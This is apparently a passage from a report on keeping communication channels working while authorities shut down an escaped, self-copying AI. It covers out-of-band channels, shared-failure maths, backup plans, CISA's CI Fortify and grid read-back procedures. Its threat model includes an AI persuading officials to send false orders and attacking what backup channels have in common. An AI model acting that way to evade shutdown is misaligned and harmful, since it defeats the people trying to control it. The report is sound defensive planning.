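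Physical limits apply even to a very capable AI. It can't read a card in a locked drawer unless somebody shows the card to a camera, and it can't send data through a cable that someone has cut. Underhill (2026) reported in *T-Mobile Cuts Network Cable to Stop Salt Typhoon Hackers* that T-Mobile cut a network cable to disrupt Salt Typhoon's access. Good cryptography sets a similar limit. A computer making a billion billion guesses a second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key, although an AI might find a flaw in the method or steal the key instead.

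None of these limits would stop an AI from persuading the people in charge. If it convinced two authorised officials that a healthy network was infected, or that an infected one was clean, they would send a genuine order that passed every check.

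## Alternative channels and how separate they are

The coordinator needs a second way to deliver signed orders in case phones and email fail or an intruder might be monitoring them. The second channel must not fail for the same reason as the first.

### What counts as out of band

MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the US government, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods and the defences against them. Its entry *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2024) describes an out-of-band channel as a separate path "not dependent on the potentially compromised primary network infrastructure". The entry's examples are secure messaging apps, encrypted phone lines, satellite communications and dedicated emergency systems.

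Whether any of these channels counts as out of band depends on what has gone wrong. The table below applies this test to four channels.

| Channel | Intruder in the company's network | Mobile carrier down | No mains power for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second chat app on a work phone | Separate if it has its own login and the phone is clean | Works only over Wi-Fi | Probably fails |
| A personal mobile on the employer's carrier | Separate | Fails | Probably fails |
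| A satellite phone calling an ordinary mobile | Separate | Fails if the mobile uses that carrier | Fails when the masts' batteries run out |
| A satellite phone calling another on the same system | Separate | Works | Works while both phones and the satellite company's ground stations have power |

A satellite phone call to an ordinary number still depends on the public phone network. The satellite passes the call down to a ground station, which hands it to that network, so the last part of the call needs the same masts and cables as any other. To avoid them, both people need satellite phones.

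Shared logins can also link channels that seem separate. Hudak (2022), in *To OOB, or Not to OOB?*, written for the security firm TrustedSec, notes that Microsoft Teams is not out of band for a company whose staff sign in to it with their normal work accounts. An intruder who controls those accounts also controls Teams. He describes a 2016 case in which attackers who were reading a victim's email learned that outside investigators had arrived and began to target them. He recommends that companies move to their out-of-band channel automatically once an incident becomes severe, without waiting for proof that someone is listening.

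A supplier's rules can also close a channel. After a ransomware attack in 2019, Baltimore's city government told employees to create free Gmail accounts. Google's security systems detected a large number of new accounts from one location, and the company locked or deleted them. A spreading AI would make blocks like this more likely, since it might also be creating accounts in bulk and suppliers would be looking for that pattern.

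A planner can test two channels by listing what each one needs and looking for anything on both lists:

- the handset, SIM card and login
- the carrier, and the trenches and ducts its cables run through
- electricity at both ends and at every point between them
- the directory in which people look up the number
- the staff who know how to use it
- the supplier, and its rules on unusual activity

### Facebook's second way in

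On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. During routine maintenance, someone at Facebook issued a command meant to measure spare capacity on the backbone, the company's private network between its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone instead. An audit tool should have blocked it but had a defect, according to BTW Media's *Meta's six-hour disappearance*.

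Facebook's name servers, which other computers use to find its websites, were still running. But nobody could reach them, because they were set to stop advertising their own addresses if they lost contact with the data centres. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* says that to outsiders it looked as if someone had pulled the cables out of every data centre at once.

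Facebook (2021) reported that its engineers could not get into the data centres' systems by the normal route, and that losing the name servers broke many of the tools they used to investigate outages. The out-of-band network, built for controlling equipment when the main network failed, was also down. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, which took extra time because it had designed the sites and their equipment to resist tampering.

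Staff also had trouble talking to each other. The Stack listed Workplace, Facebook's messaging product for companies, among the services that went down. CircleID's *Numerous Lessons We Can Learn From the Facebook Outage and Its Mistakes* (2021) quotes an employee who told NBC News that people were "just sort of standing around" and couldn't even open third-party tools. This may be because staff signed in to those tools through Facebook's own systems.

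Facebook did not explain why the out-of-band network failed. One contributor to the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list (NANOG, 2021) asked whether losing the name servers had broken it. If so, the out-of-band network had its own connections but depended on the main network's name servers, and a planner would not see that dependency on a map of the cables. Facebook had rehearsed large failures, but never the loss of its whole backbone.

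No attacker caused the outage, and it happened at a company with far more engineers and money than most data-centre operators. A second channel at a smaller firm could easily contain a similar undiscovered flaw.

### Why separation matters more than number

Suppose an office has two channels, and each is down 10 per cent of the time when someone needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that both are down is:

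0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 per cent

Now suppose that half of each channel's failures come from a cause they share, such as a power cut. The shared cause then strikes 5 per cent of the time and takes out both. Each channel also has a 5 per cent chance of failing for a reason of its own. The chance that both are down is approximately:

0.05 + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.0525, or 5.25 per cent

Reliability engineers use beta (*β*) for the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause shared by all the channels. If each of *n* channels fails with probability *p*, the chance of losing all of them is roughly *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ. Adding channels shrinks only the second term, so with *p* at 0.1 and *β* at 0.5, the total stays above 5 per cent however many channels the office adds.

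| Channels | Chance that all are down |
|---|---|
| One | 10% |
| Two, sharing half their failures | 5.25% |
| Three, sharing half their failures | 5.01% |
| One, plus a fully separate channel that fails half the time | 5% |
| One, plus a fully separate channel that fails a fifth of the time | 2% |
| Two fully separate channels that each fail a tenth of the time | 1% |

An old radio that works only half the time is slightly more useful as a backup than a second mobile phone that works 90 per cent of the time but shares half its failures with the first.

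In the earlier call tree, one channel with a 90 per cent success rate reached about 819 of 1,110 sites. Adding a second channel that shares half its failures with the first raises that to about 950, or to 1,078 if the two are fully separate. These figures are averages, and if a carrier failed, the missing sites would be clustered together, perhaps in the region where the AI was spreading.

*β* is hard to estimate. An office might go years without losing both channels, so it can't measure *β* from its own records. An emergency could also change *β*. Two carriers with separate networks might almost never fail together in a normal year, then both go down when a government cuts the region's power to stop an AI. An AI that could choose which systems to attack would also look for whatever the channels had in common.

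### Four families of alternative

Most alternatives fall into four groups: priority access to public networks, networks an organisation owns, satellites and long-distance radio, and one-way broadcasts or messengers.

| Channel | Reach | Delay | Capacity | What it still needs | How the receiver can check the sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority calling | Ordinary phone numbers | Seconds | One conversation | A working public network | Code card or call-back |
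| A utility's own radio | One company's area | Seconds | Short spoken messages, shared channel | Company masts and their power | Familiar voice, plus a code |
| Private fibre | Fixed sites | Almost none | Very high | Intact cable, powered equipment | Known line, if nobody has broken into the equipment |
| Satellite phone | Most of the world, outdoors | Seconds | One conversation or a text | The satellite company and its ground stations | Code card or call-back |
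| High-frequency radio | Hundreds or thousands of kilometres | Minutes to hours | A few sentences at a time | Trained operators, batteries, suitable conditions | Code card or signature |
| Broadcast alert | Everyone in an area | Seconds to minutes | A few lines, with no reply | Transmitters and receivers | Signature at the broadcaster |
| Courier | Anywhere with a passable road | Hours | Very high | Fuel and a driver | Signature on the document |

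### Priority on public networks

The United States has two priority-calling services. With the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS), the caller rings an access number and enters a PIN from a card. With the Wireless Priority Service (WPS), the caller dials \*272 before the number on an enrolled mobile phone. CISA runs both, and companies that operate critical infrastructure can apply. Both services put the caller at the front of the queue for the next free connection, without cutting off calls already in progress.

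Priority calling is a good remedy for congestion. A priority call would probably have got through in the earlier example, where 76 per cent of ordinary calls failed. But priority can't help if the carrier is down, and the GETS PIN identifies the caller only to the phone companies, so the technician who answers still can't tell from it who is speaking.

FirstNet goes further, because it can move other users off a crowded mast to make room for emergency services. It still depends on AT&T, and its users lost service for more than two hours in the outage of February 2024. The FirstNet Authority oversees AT&T's contract, but the 2012 law that created it ends its mandate after 15 years, in February 2027, unless Congress extends it. Anyone whose plan relies on FirstNet should find out what will replace that oversight.

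### Networks that utilities own

Many electricity, gas and water companies run their own two-way radio systems, and some electricity companies have fibre-optic cables along their power lines. Their crews have to work during power cuts, when the public network may be failing, so the companies usually equip their radio masts with batteries or generators.

These networks are mostly separate from the phone companies, but an intruder who has reached the owner's computers that manage the radio system may have compromised the crews' backup along with their email. Some owners also rent part of the route from a carrier or put their antennas on the carrier's masts. Two carriers' cables may share a trench, where one digger can cut both.

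Private networks also have limited reach. An electricity company's control room can contact its own substations, but its radios probably can't reach a data centre or a nearby water company. During a shutdown, the electricity company could carry out an order over its own network but would need another channel to receive it.

### Satellites and high-frequency radio

Kaufman (2024), in *SHARES*, a slide presentation for radio operators, asks how anyone would coordinate the restoration of an electricity grid without phones or the internet. In answer, Kaufman first warns that mobile phones, satellite phones and two-way radio networks all depend on vulnerable infrastructure, which needs power, water, fuel and people.

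On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers broke into the management system of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite service and wiped the software on tens of thousands of customers' modems across Europe. The satellite was unharmed, but those customers could not use it. A German wind-turbine company lost its remote connection to thousands of turbines. A skilled AI could try the same approach, so planners should treat a satellite company as another computer network that might fail.

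High-frequency (HF) radio needs much less equipment. Signals between about 3 and 30 megahertz can bounce off electrically charged layers high in the atmosphere and come down hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Two operators can therefore communicate with no equipment between their stations, which can run on car batteries if necessary. The layers change with the time of day and the Sun's activity, so an operator may have to change frequency or wait.

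SHARES, short for SHAred RESources, is an American programme for using HF radio in emergencies. CISA's *SHARES FAQs* describe a voluntary network of stations belonging to governments, industry and disaster-response organisations. A message travels in steps:

1. The sender looks up the recipient's station and frequency in the SHARES handbook.
2. If the sender can't reach that station directly, another member's station accepts the message.
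3. Stations pass it on until one of them can deliver it to the person it is for.

CISA describes this procedure in *SHAred RESources (SHARES) High Frequency (HF) Radio Program*. SHARES has working groups on sending email by radio and on "phone patches", which connect a radio operator to a telephone line (CISA's *SHARES HF Working Group*). A phone patch helps when one end still has phone service, but the call then depends on the public network again.

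Some of the relevant companies, such as cable operators, can already join SHARES. SCTE, the cable industry's engineering society, wrote a guide for them, *United States Department of Homeland Security SHARES Overview* (2017). Volunteers from the Army's or Air Force's auxiliary radio service can also join, but CISA's *SHARES Registration Information* requires a regional director to confirm their membership in that service first. This check limits who can register, but it doesn't prevent outsiders from using the frequency.

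The present size of the SHARES network is uncertain. The National Communications System, which used to run it, counted more than 1,400 stations in a fact sheet archived in 2012. CISA's support contract was due to end on 29 September 2026, and in June the agency forecast a five-year replacement worth $2 million to $5 million, according to HigherGov's *SHAred RESources (SHARES) Contingency Communications Program* (2026). The forecast was an early plan and doesn't show that CISA has awarded the contract. Members own their stations, so they could keep transmitting during a gap between contracts, but the contract covers the database and technical support that help them find each other.

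Licensed radio amateurs could add many more operators. American rules normally forbid them from encrypting messages to hide their meaning, so anyone could listen to any order they relayed. A digital signature should be allowed because it leaves the text readable.

HF radio's low speed would hinder an AI just as the slowed internet links discussed earlier would. At 300 bits per second, a modest rate for such a link, a standard text message takes about four seconds to send, and Palisade's 54-gigabyte model would take about 46 years to copy. An agent is less likely to send commands over the link if the radio is kept unconnected to any computer network and a person writes down each message.

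### Broadcasts and couriers

A broadcast alert can reach millions of people at once, but the AI would receive it too. This makes it a poor way to send a plan for switching off particular machines. It could still tell staff to go to work or turn on a satellite phone, and would reveal little to the AI if the recipients already had printed instructions.

A courier can deliver a document of any length when the network is down, if the recipient can wait as long as people did in Afghanistan. Paper is safer than a memory stick, which could carry a copy of the AI or another harmful program into a clean site. The courier also has to find the way without an online map.

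### A telephone for network engineers

The people who run large networks once built a hotline called INOC-DBA, short for Inter-Network Operations Center Dial-By-ASN. An ASN is the number that identifies each separately run network on the internet. A member reached the engineers at another network by dialling its ASN, without having to find a name or get past a switchboard. Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet infrastructure, announced the system in 2002 and passed its administration to Brazil's national computer emergency team in 2015.

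It is unclear whether the INOC-DBA phone system still runs, or how many network operators would answer. Even a working phone might be on the desk of an engineer who left years ago, so a company should place test calls before including the system in a plan.

INOC-DBA let engineers find the right person to call, and its closed membership made a caller less likely to be a stranger. But its phones made their calls over the internet, so they couldn't be relied on if the internet failed. A phone connected only through Facebook's network, for example, would have stopped working in the outage of 4 October 2021. To use such a directory in a shutdown, engineers would need to print it, with a satellite phone number or radio frequency beside each ASN.

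### Direct lines between governments

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The delay led the two governments to agree the next year to set up the Washington–Moscow hotline. It carried text rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate and consult before answering.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow also had two routes. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio link through Tangier served as a backup. The backup was needed because the cable was vulnerable to accidents. A bulldozer operator cut it near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up. Under a 1971 agreement, the two governments added two satellite links, one through the international Intelsat system and one through Soviet satellites, with ground stations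 in both countries. Operators exchange test messages around the clock. The hotline is a good example of separation because its routes used different equipment, crossed different territory and did not all depend on one government's satellites.

Leaders may not be using a link even if it works. In November 2024, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that a secure line between the Russian and US presidents existed but was not in use at the time.

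A line between two capitals also excludes every other country. CATALINK, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, aims to prevent or limit conflict by building "a resilient global communications system". Leaders of many countries would use simple, dedicated devices to send short texts over whatever links survived. The institute still listed CATALINK among its projects in 2026, but it remains a proposal.

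### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. The next day, China's State Council announced a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. *Urgent* (2026), a short report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the agreement similarly.

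The players in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted this kind of back channel. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on 10 November as a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) gave 27 November as the date of the next talks. No public account of their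 outcome had appeared by early December.

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first talks. Both deal mainly with economic policy, so each side would also need people who can recognise a hijacked server. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff. He says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell the other country. He suggests that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital.

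Triolo's threshold would be much more useful for stopping a spreading AI, since the copies might cross the border long before any hospital closed. It would also produce many more alerts, and companies and intelligence agencies might object because each one could reveal what an AI can do or how someone detected it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well both sides protect this information.

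### When nobody picks up

Governments have sometimes deliberately left a hotline unanswered. On 4 February 2023, immediately after American forces shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, had complained in 2021 that an existing hotline to China rang for hours in an empty room when Americans used it.

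In April 2023, North Korea stopped answering South Korea's routine calls. The South noticed at once because the two sides normally spoke twice a day. Regular test calls can reveal that the other side has stopped answering, but they can't force it to respond.

In these cases the equipment may have been working perfectly. The refusals came during disputes between governments, and an AI that threatened both of them might give them a stronger reason to talk. But early in such an emergency, each might suspect the other of releasing it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before they face one. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a crisis-communication working group of their armed forces held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

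A call to a data centre's emergency line can also go unanswered because the room is empty, especially at night, without anyone refusing it. The satellite phone may have a flat battery or be indoors, where it can't receive a signal.

### Putting the channels in order

A shutdown order won't arrive if the coordinator sends it by satellite while the technician is waiting by a radio, even if both channels work. The American armed forces avoid this with a PACE plan, which ranks four channels as primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. Everyone has the same list and the same rules for moving down it.

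The plan below is an invented example. A company runs two data centres 150 kilometres apart and rents computers to AI developers. During a shutdown, the coordinator has to reach the duty manager at each site.

| Level | Channel | Move to the next level when |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Duty manager's mobile, on carrier A | Two calls fail within five minutes, or the caller fails a code-card check |
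| Alternate | A conference app on dedicated tablets, with separate logins, over carrier B | Five more minutes pass without a verified contact |
| Contingency | A satellite phone at each end, always on and wired to an outside antenna | Ten more minutes pass |
| Emergency | HF radio through SHARES, while a driver sets out with a printed, signed order | Keep trying both |

The company can test the plan on paper by asking which levels would survive each type of failure.

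| Event | Primary | Alternate | Contingency | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier A fails | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder controls the company's logins | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The government disconnects the public internet | Perhaps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Power is off across the region for a day | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, with charged batteries | Yes |
| The satellite company fails | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

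At least one channel keeps working in each event in the table, but only if the company has checked the following details. Carrier B must not rent its local masts or cables from carrier A. The tablets' logins must not send a recovery code to a company email address. The satellite phone needs its own battery, because an order to switch off the data centre may include the generators that charge the phone.

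Under these rules, a coordinator who can't get through moves to the emergency level after 20 minutes. If the driver needs two hours, a site that can't use the radio gets the order after 140 minutes. At the upper-limit growth rate from Palisade's simulation, the AI would have about six times as many copies by then. The company could send the driver at the same time as the first phone call, which would save 20 minutes but waste a journey whenever the phone worked.

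An intruder can also exploit the extra channels. If an impostor has an independent 5 per cent chance of controlling each of the four, the chance of controlling at least one is about 18.5 per cent. A site that accepts an unverified order from any of them would be easier to fool than a site with only a phone. The duty manager should therefore demand the same code or signature at every level, including from the driver at the gate.

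Hudak advises companies to test an out-of-band system at least once a year and suggests setting up tablets in advance so that nobody has to remember how to connect. A realistic test would start with an unannounced failure. If staff have to call each other's mobiles to find the satellite phone, the backup depends on the mobile network in a way the company's plan did not account for.

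## Procedures for operators of critical infrastructure

The companies that run power, water, phone and transport systems have two jobs in a coordinated shutdown, and one night shift could face both. Responders may ask them to cut electricity or connections to an AI, and a control-room engineer who receives a shutdown order by satellite phone still has to carry it out safely. Meanwhile, hospitals, households and the responders themselves need the same companies to keep working, perhaps while the companies' own networks are failing.

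Some operators can choose more precisely than others which customers to serve. CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation* reports that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that energy and transport companies can favour one load or cargo over another, but that water systems aren't necessarily designed that way. An electricity company might therefore be able to cut off a data centre and keep a nearby hospital connected, if its engineers know which lines feed which building.

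### What CISA wants operators to prepare

CISA launched its CI Fortify programme on 5 May 2026. Most security advice is about keeping intruders out. DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026) reports that Matthew Rogers, who leads CISA's work on industrial control systems, said CI Fortify is about what to do when intruders get in.

On its CI Fortify page, CISA tells operators to assume that telecommunications, the internet, vendors and other outside services will be unreliable in a conflict. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA also tells them to assume that "threat actors will have some access to the OT network". OT (operational technology) refers to the computers that control pumps, turbines and switches.

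The programme has two parts. The first is isolation, in which an operator deliberately disconnects its operational technology from outside networks and keeps the service running. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The operator identifies customers whose supply it must not interrupt, such as military bases and lifeline services, and sets a minimum level of service for them.
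2. Engineers work out which equipment they need to meet that target, and what the equipment depends on.
3. They rewrite their plans so that the equipment can run safely for weeks to months without vendors, remote monitoring, cloud software or the business network.
4. Managers find out which federal agency coordinates their sector in a crisis, and set up backup channels to it. Energy companies deal with the Department of Energy, and water companies with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

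Recovery is for cases where isolation fails and an intruder damages the equipment. Operators should document their systems and back up important files, then practise replacing components and running the plant by hand. They should also look for repairs that need an outside connection. Some industrial software, for example, has to contact a licensing server before it will run, so a plant could be unable to start it even with an intact backup.

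Running equipment by hand for weeks takes many people. Suppose a small water company normally monitors 12 remote pumps and tanks from one screen. If each visit takes 30 minutes including the drive, one crew needs six hours to visit them all, and two crews need three. Keeping two crews of two people on the road day and night takes 672 hours of work a week, or about 17 full-time employees. The crews also need a radio or phone to report what they find.

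### Disconnecting in stages

CISA's page is fairly general. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), a guide published in July with CISA and other agencies, is much more detailed and includes a five-stage plan for a fictional electricity transmission company. The table adds the likely consequences for staff.

| Stage | What the company disconnects | What its staff must then do |
|---|---|---|
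| 1 | Remote workers' access to the control systems | Come to the site, or phone someone there |
| 2 | Access from other computers on the premises | Go to the control room or the equipment |
| 3 | All links between the control systems and other company networks | Pass on readings and work orders by voice or on paper |
| 4 | Less important links to other companies' control systems | Phone those companies with routine information |
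| 5 | Every remaining link | Agree each change with neighbours and the grid operator by voice |

Each stage replaces some automatic data with conversation. A company at stage five therefore depends more than usual on its phones and radios, just when CISA expects the phones to be unreliable. To address this, the guide advises companies to record routine and emergency contact details for every link to another organisation, and to work through the effects of disconnection with those organisations beforehand.

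Operators should also keep a secure printed copy of the plan and test the isolation of all their vital systems. Testing only one system may miss something it shares with the others, such as a time server or the directory that translates computer names into addresses. After disconnecting, engineers should keep checking that nobody has accidentally reconnected the networks.

The agencies tell operators to treat any service from a phone company as potentially hostile and to use a separate device to encrypt the data that crosses it. This advice is consistent with the Salt Typhoon hacks, in which intruders got inside carriers' networks. Operators also need an emergency plan in case the carrier fails.

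Isolation also creates risks. Computers stop receiving security updates, and staff have to carry files in on memory sticks. The machine that scans those sticks for harmful software may be out of date too.

### What carries over to an AI emergency

CISA designed the programme for a conflict with another state, particularly one in which China sabotages Western infrastructure to deter interference in an invasion of Taiwan. Its two assumptions also fit a spreading AI quite well. An AI might disrupt telecommunications, or governments might disconnect them to contain it. The AI might also have entered some control systems before anyone noticed.

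Isolation could be effective against an AI agent inside a plant. A typical industrial controller is far too weak to run a large language model, so the agent would probably be sending commands from a more powerful computer elsewhere. Cutting the link would stop the commands, but it would not remove an ordinary program that the agent had left behind, such as one that opens a valve at a set time.

The planned duration of "weeks to months" is harder to apply to a spreading AI, because it is a judgement about a geopolitical crisis and nobody knows how long removing the AI would take. MITRE (2025) reached a similar timescale after a classified tabletop exercise in December 2024, in which more than 200 people from 70 organisations worked through a long cyber conflict. MITRE also had human opponents in mind, who might stop because of a ceasefire or a threat of retaliation.

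The biggest difference is that CI Fortify is meant to keep customers supplied, while a shutdown plan may require an electricity company to cut a customer off. The company could prepare for both at once. While its engineers list the hospitals and military bases that must keep their power, they could also list the large computing sites, along with the switches that disconnect each site, the location of its generators and a phone number for the person who can stop them. That list would be very useful to an attacker, so the company would have to protect it as carefully as the isolation plan.

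### Who decides, and who pays

An operator could follow CI Fortify perfectly and still not know when to isolate. The May guidance covers backup channels to the responsible federal agency. The July guide covers contacts with other companies but leaves each organisation to define its own triggers for each stage. A power company might disconnect at noon while a neighbouring one, with different triggers, was still expecting data from it. There is no common signal for reconnecting either.

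The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council could help electricity companies communicate during an AI shutdown. It is the main link between the industry and the federal government in national emergencies, according to the American Public Power Association's *Grid Security Issue Brief*. A shutdown would also involve cloud and phone companies, and the order in which they all acted would matter. If the power company acted first, it could cut power to the phone company's equipment before the phone company had passed on its own instructions.

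In *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*, Castellanos recommends that electricity companies set up ways to communicate with neighbouring utilities, grid operators and priority customers without relying on commercial telecoms. He works for a security firm that could benefit from the extra spending, but the advice follows from CISA's assumption that the phones may fail.

Funding is a more serious gap. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA’s CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure* points out that the programme is voluntary and that federal grants are small compared with the work required. New York has set aside $2.5 million to help smaller water utilities improve their security, enough for individual upgrades but not for redesigning the sector. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity academic at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, doubts that many companies will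 pay to keep spare systems running so that they can "unplug and seamlessly transition".

CISA offers free expert assessments and had begun a few by May, but layoffs and retirements had badly depleted the regional offices that do much of this work. The government has approved 329 new hires across the agency. In September, the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, relayed critics' concern that small operators would struggle to find comparable help at an affordable price. But some of the preparation, such as printing a contact list, costs very little.

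### Three months in Australia

CISA modelled its programme on *CI Fortify*, advice the Australian Signals Directorate issued in October 2025. Both encourage operators to prepare for isolation and rebuilding, but the Australian advice has a more definite planning target, which ComplexDiscovery describes as isolation for up to three months while essential services continue.

Specifying how many days to prepare for helps operators order supplies. A water plant that uses 200 kilograms of chlorine a day needs 2.8 tonnes to last two weeks and 18 tonnes to last 90 days. An American plant manager told to prepare for "weeks to months" could justify either amount. The larger stock is safer in a long emergency, but storing that much of a poisonous chemical is also dangerous.

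Under Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, a minister can, as a last resort, authorise officials to direct an operator to take or stop an action during a serious incident. Colgan and colleagues found no comparably quick route in the United States for cutting off an escaped AI's electricity. Nobody has tested whether the Australian Act would let officials order an operator to disconnect a paying customer to stop an AI.

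### Telling customers and partners

Operators that disconnect also have to tell everyone who depends on them. CISA's *Communicating Under Pressure* (2026), published on 2 September with the FBI and agencies from four other countries, is a guide for companies whose services have failed, whether or not an attacker caused it. The agencies want each company to choose three people in advance:

- an incident lead, who runs the response
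- a communications lead, who manages what the company tells people inside and outside it
- a spokesperson, who is the only one to speak in public

The company should decide when to alert people, name alternates for its main contacts and agree who must approve a message. It should also set up and regularly test backup channels. The guide's examples are backup email, texts, phone trees, radios, out-of-band communications and conference lines. An outage at one mobile carrier could disable several of these.

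Messages should begin with what has happened and what the reader should do. CISA and its partners advise against vague phrases such as "service degradation" and recommend including the time in every update, even when there is nothing new to report. A phone company that had blocked part of its network might write: "At 14:10 we disconnected our business internet service in two regions. Voice calls still work. You do not need to do anything. Next update at 14:40." This would give customers less reason to call the company and add to the congestion.

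The agencies recommend one official source for public updates, such as a web page. Few people could read it during an internet shutdown, so the company would also need to agree on a radio station or another broadcaster. The agencies also warn companies against publishing details that could help an attacker or disrupt containment, and this warning would also apply to an AI reading the updates. Their guide doesn't explain how a recipient can check that an update is genuine. For orders between companies, operators would have to add the code cards or signatures described earlier.

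### Rules for grid control rooms

North America's electricity companies already follow binding rules on who must be able to talk to whom. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the high-voltage grid, and companies can be fined for breaking them.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's standard COM-001 requires the control centres that run the transmission grid and balance supply with demand to have an alternative to their everyday communication channel that does not use the same infrastructure. They must test the alternative at least once a month. If a test fails, they have two hours to start a repair or name a replacement. If the everyday channel fails for half an hour or more, they must notify the companies affected within an hour of detecting the failure.

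These rules are stricter than the ones most offices have for their phones, but they leave a gap that matters for a shutdown. COM-001 requires power-plant operators and local distribution companies to have a working channel to the control centres, but not an alternative one. It also doesn't require a line to a data centre, which is usually just a customer. An order could therefore pass reliably between two control rooms but fail to reach the site.

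COM-002 covers what people say when they give or receive operating instructions, which are commands to change or preserve the state of grid equipment. The person receiving a spoken instruction must repeat it, but not necessarily word for word. The sender then confirms the repetition is correct or gives the instruction again. If no answer comes, the sender must take another action. Companies must train staff in this procedure before allowing them to give or receive operating instructions.

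### A read-back for one data centre

Suppose a data centre called Eastgate draws 300 megawatts through two power lines from Northfield substation, and officials have lawfully ordered its disconnection. The transmission company's controller phones the engineer responsible for the switches, and they first authenticate each other with a code card.

1. At 02:10 the controller says that she is giving an operating instruction. He is to open breakers 41 and 43 at Northfield at 02:20, disconnecting Eastgate, and to leave them open until she gives a new instruction.
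2. The engineer repeats this, but says breakers 41 and 34. Breaker 34 feeds a hospital.
3. She tells him that this is wrong and gives the whole instruction again.
4. He repeats it with the right numbers, the time and the condition for closing the breakers.
5. She confirms that he has it right. He now has permission to act.
6. At 02:21 he rings back to report that both breakers are open and that no power is flowing on either line.

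The rule requires the repetition and the confirmation, but not the final report. The data centre might still be running on its own generators, so the controller or a colleague must call the site manager and go through a second read-back, this time of the instruction to stop the generators and keep them off.

Read-back, in which the engineer repeats the order to the caller, takes perhaps half a minute. If 2 per cent of the 1,110 sites in the earlier call tree misheard their orders, about 22 would do the wrong thing. If read-back caught 19 out of 20 of these mistakes, only about one would. Both rates are assumptions, and read-back only catches mishearing. An impostor can confirm that the engineer has repeated a false order correctly, and an engineer can accurately repeat an order to disconnect the wrong data centre.

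COM-002 is weaker when one person gives an instruction to many at once, because it then requires confirmation from only one recipient. If 50 sites were on the call and each had a 90 per cent chance of hearing the order, at least one would almost certainly confirm, but about five would have missed it. A coordinator disconnecting an AI should call the roll and ring back every site that didn't answer.

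Control room staff also have to consider how many data centres they disconnect together. HSToday's *Interdependency* warns that data centres can make the grid unstable by disconnecting themselves when its voltage fluctuates. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand in northern Virginia left the grid almost at once after a fault, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. Disconnecting five sites the size of Eastgate together would have the same effect. Grid operators would probably want to disconnect them one after another, so the plan should specify the order.

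### Restarting after a blackout

If an AI emergency ended in a widespread power cut, control rooms would have to rebuild the grid piece by piece. Most power stations need electricity to start, so engineers begin with the few that don't and use them to power a line to the next station. They connect customers in small groups, because too much demand would stop the generators again. Eventually they join the separate working areas.

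People have to talk at every step of restoring power, since an engineer who connects a town too early can undo hours of work. NERC's restoration standards require transmission companies to have a plan and regional coordinators to hold two drills or simulations a year. The coordinator directs or authorises the joining of areas run by different companies. As the Iberian blackout showed, the public phone network may be running out of battery power by then.

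In 2017, American regulators and NERC studied how volunteer companies would restore power without the computer systems that normally show them the state of the grid. *Planning Restoration Absent SCADA or EMS* concluded that the companies could still carry out their restoration plans, but more slowly. They would need more people in the field to read instruments and more voice calls to report the readings. The study reviewed plans and interviews and did not include a test on a live grid.

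If an AI might still be present at the Eastgate data centre, control rooms would need an extra instruction to leave its breakers open while they restored power to the surrounding streets. The breakers would have to stay open until someone with the authority to do so had cleared the site, because servers may start automatically when the power returns, and a dormant copy of the AI could start with them.

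### What exercises can show

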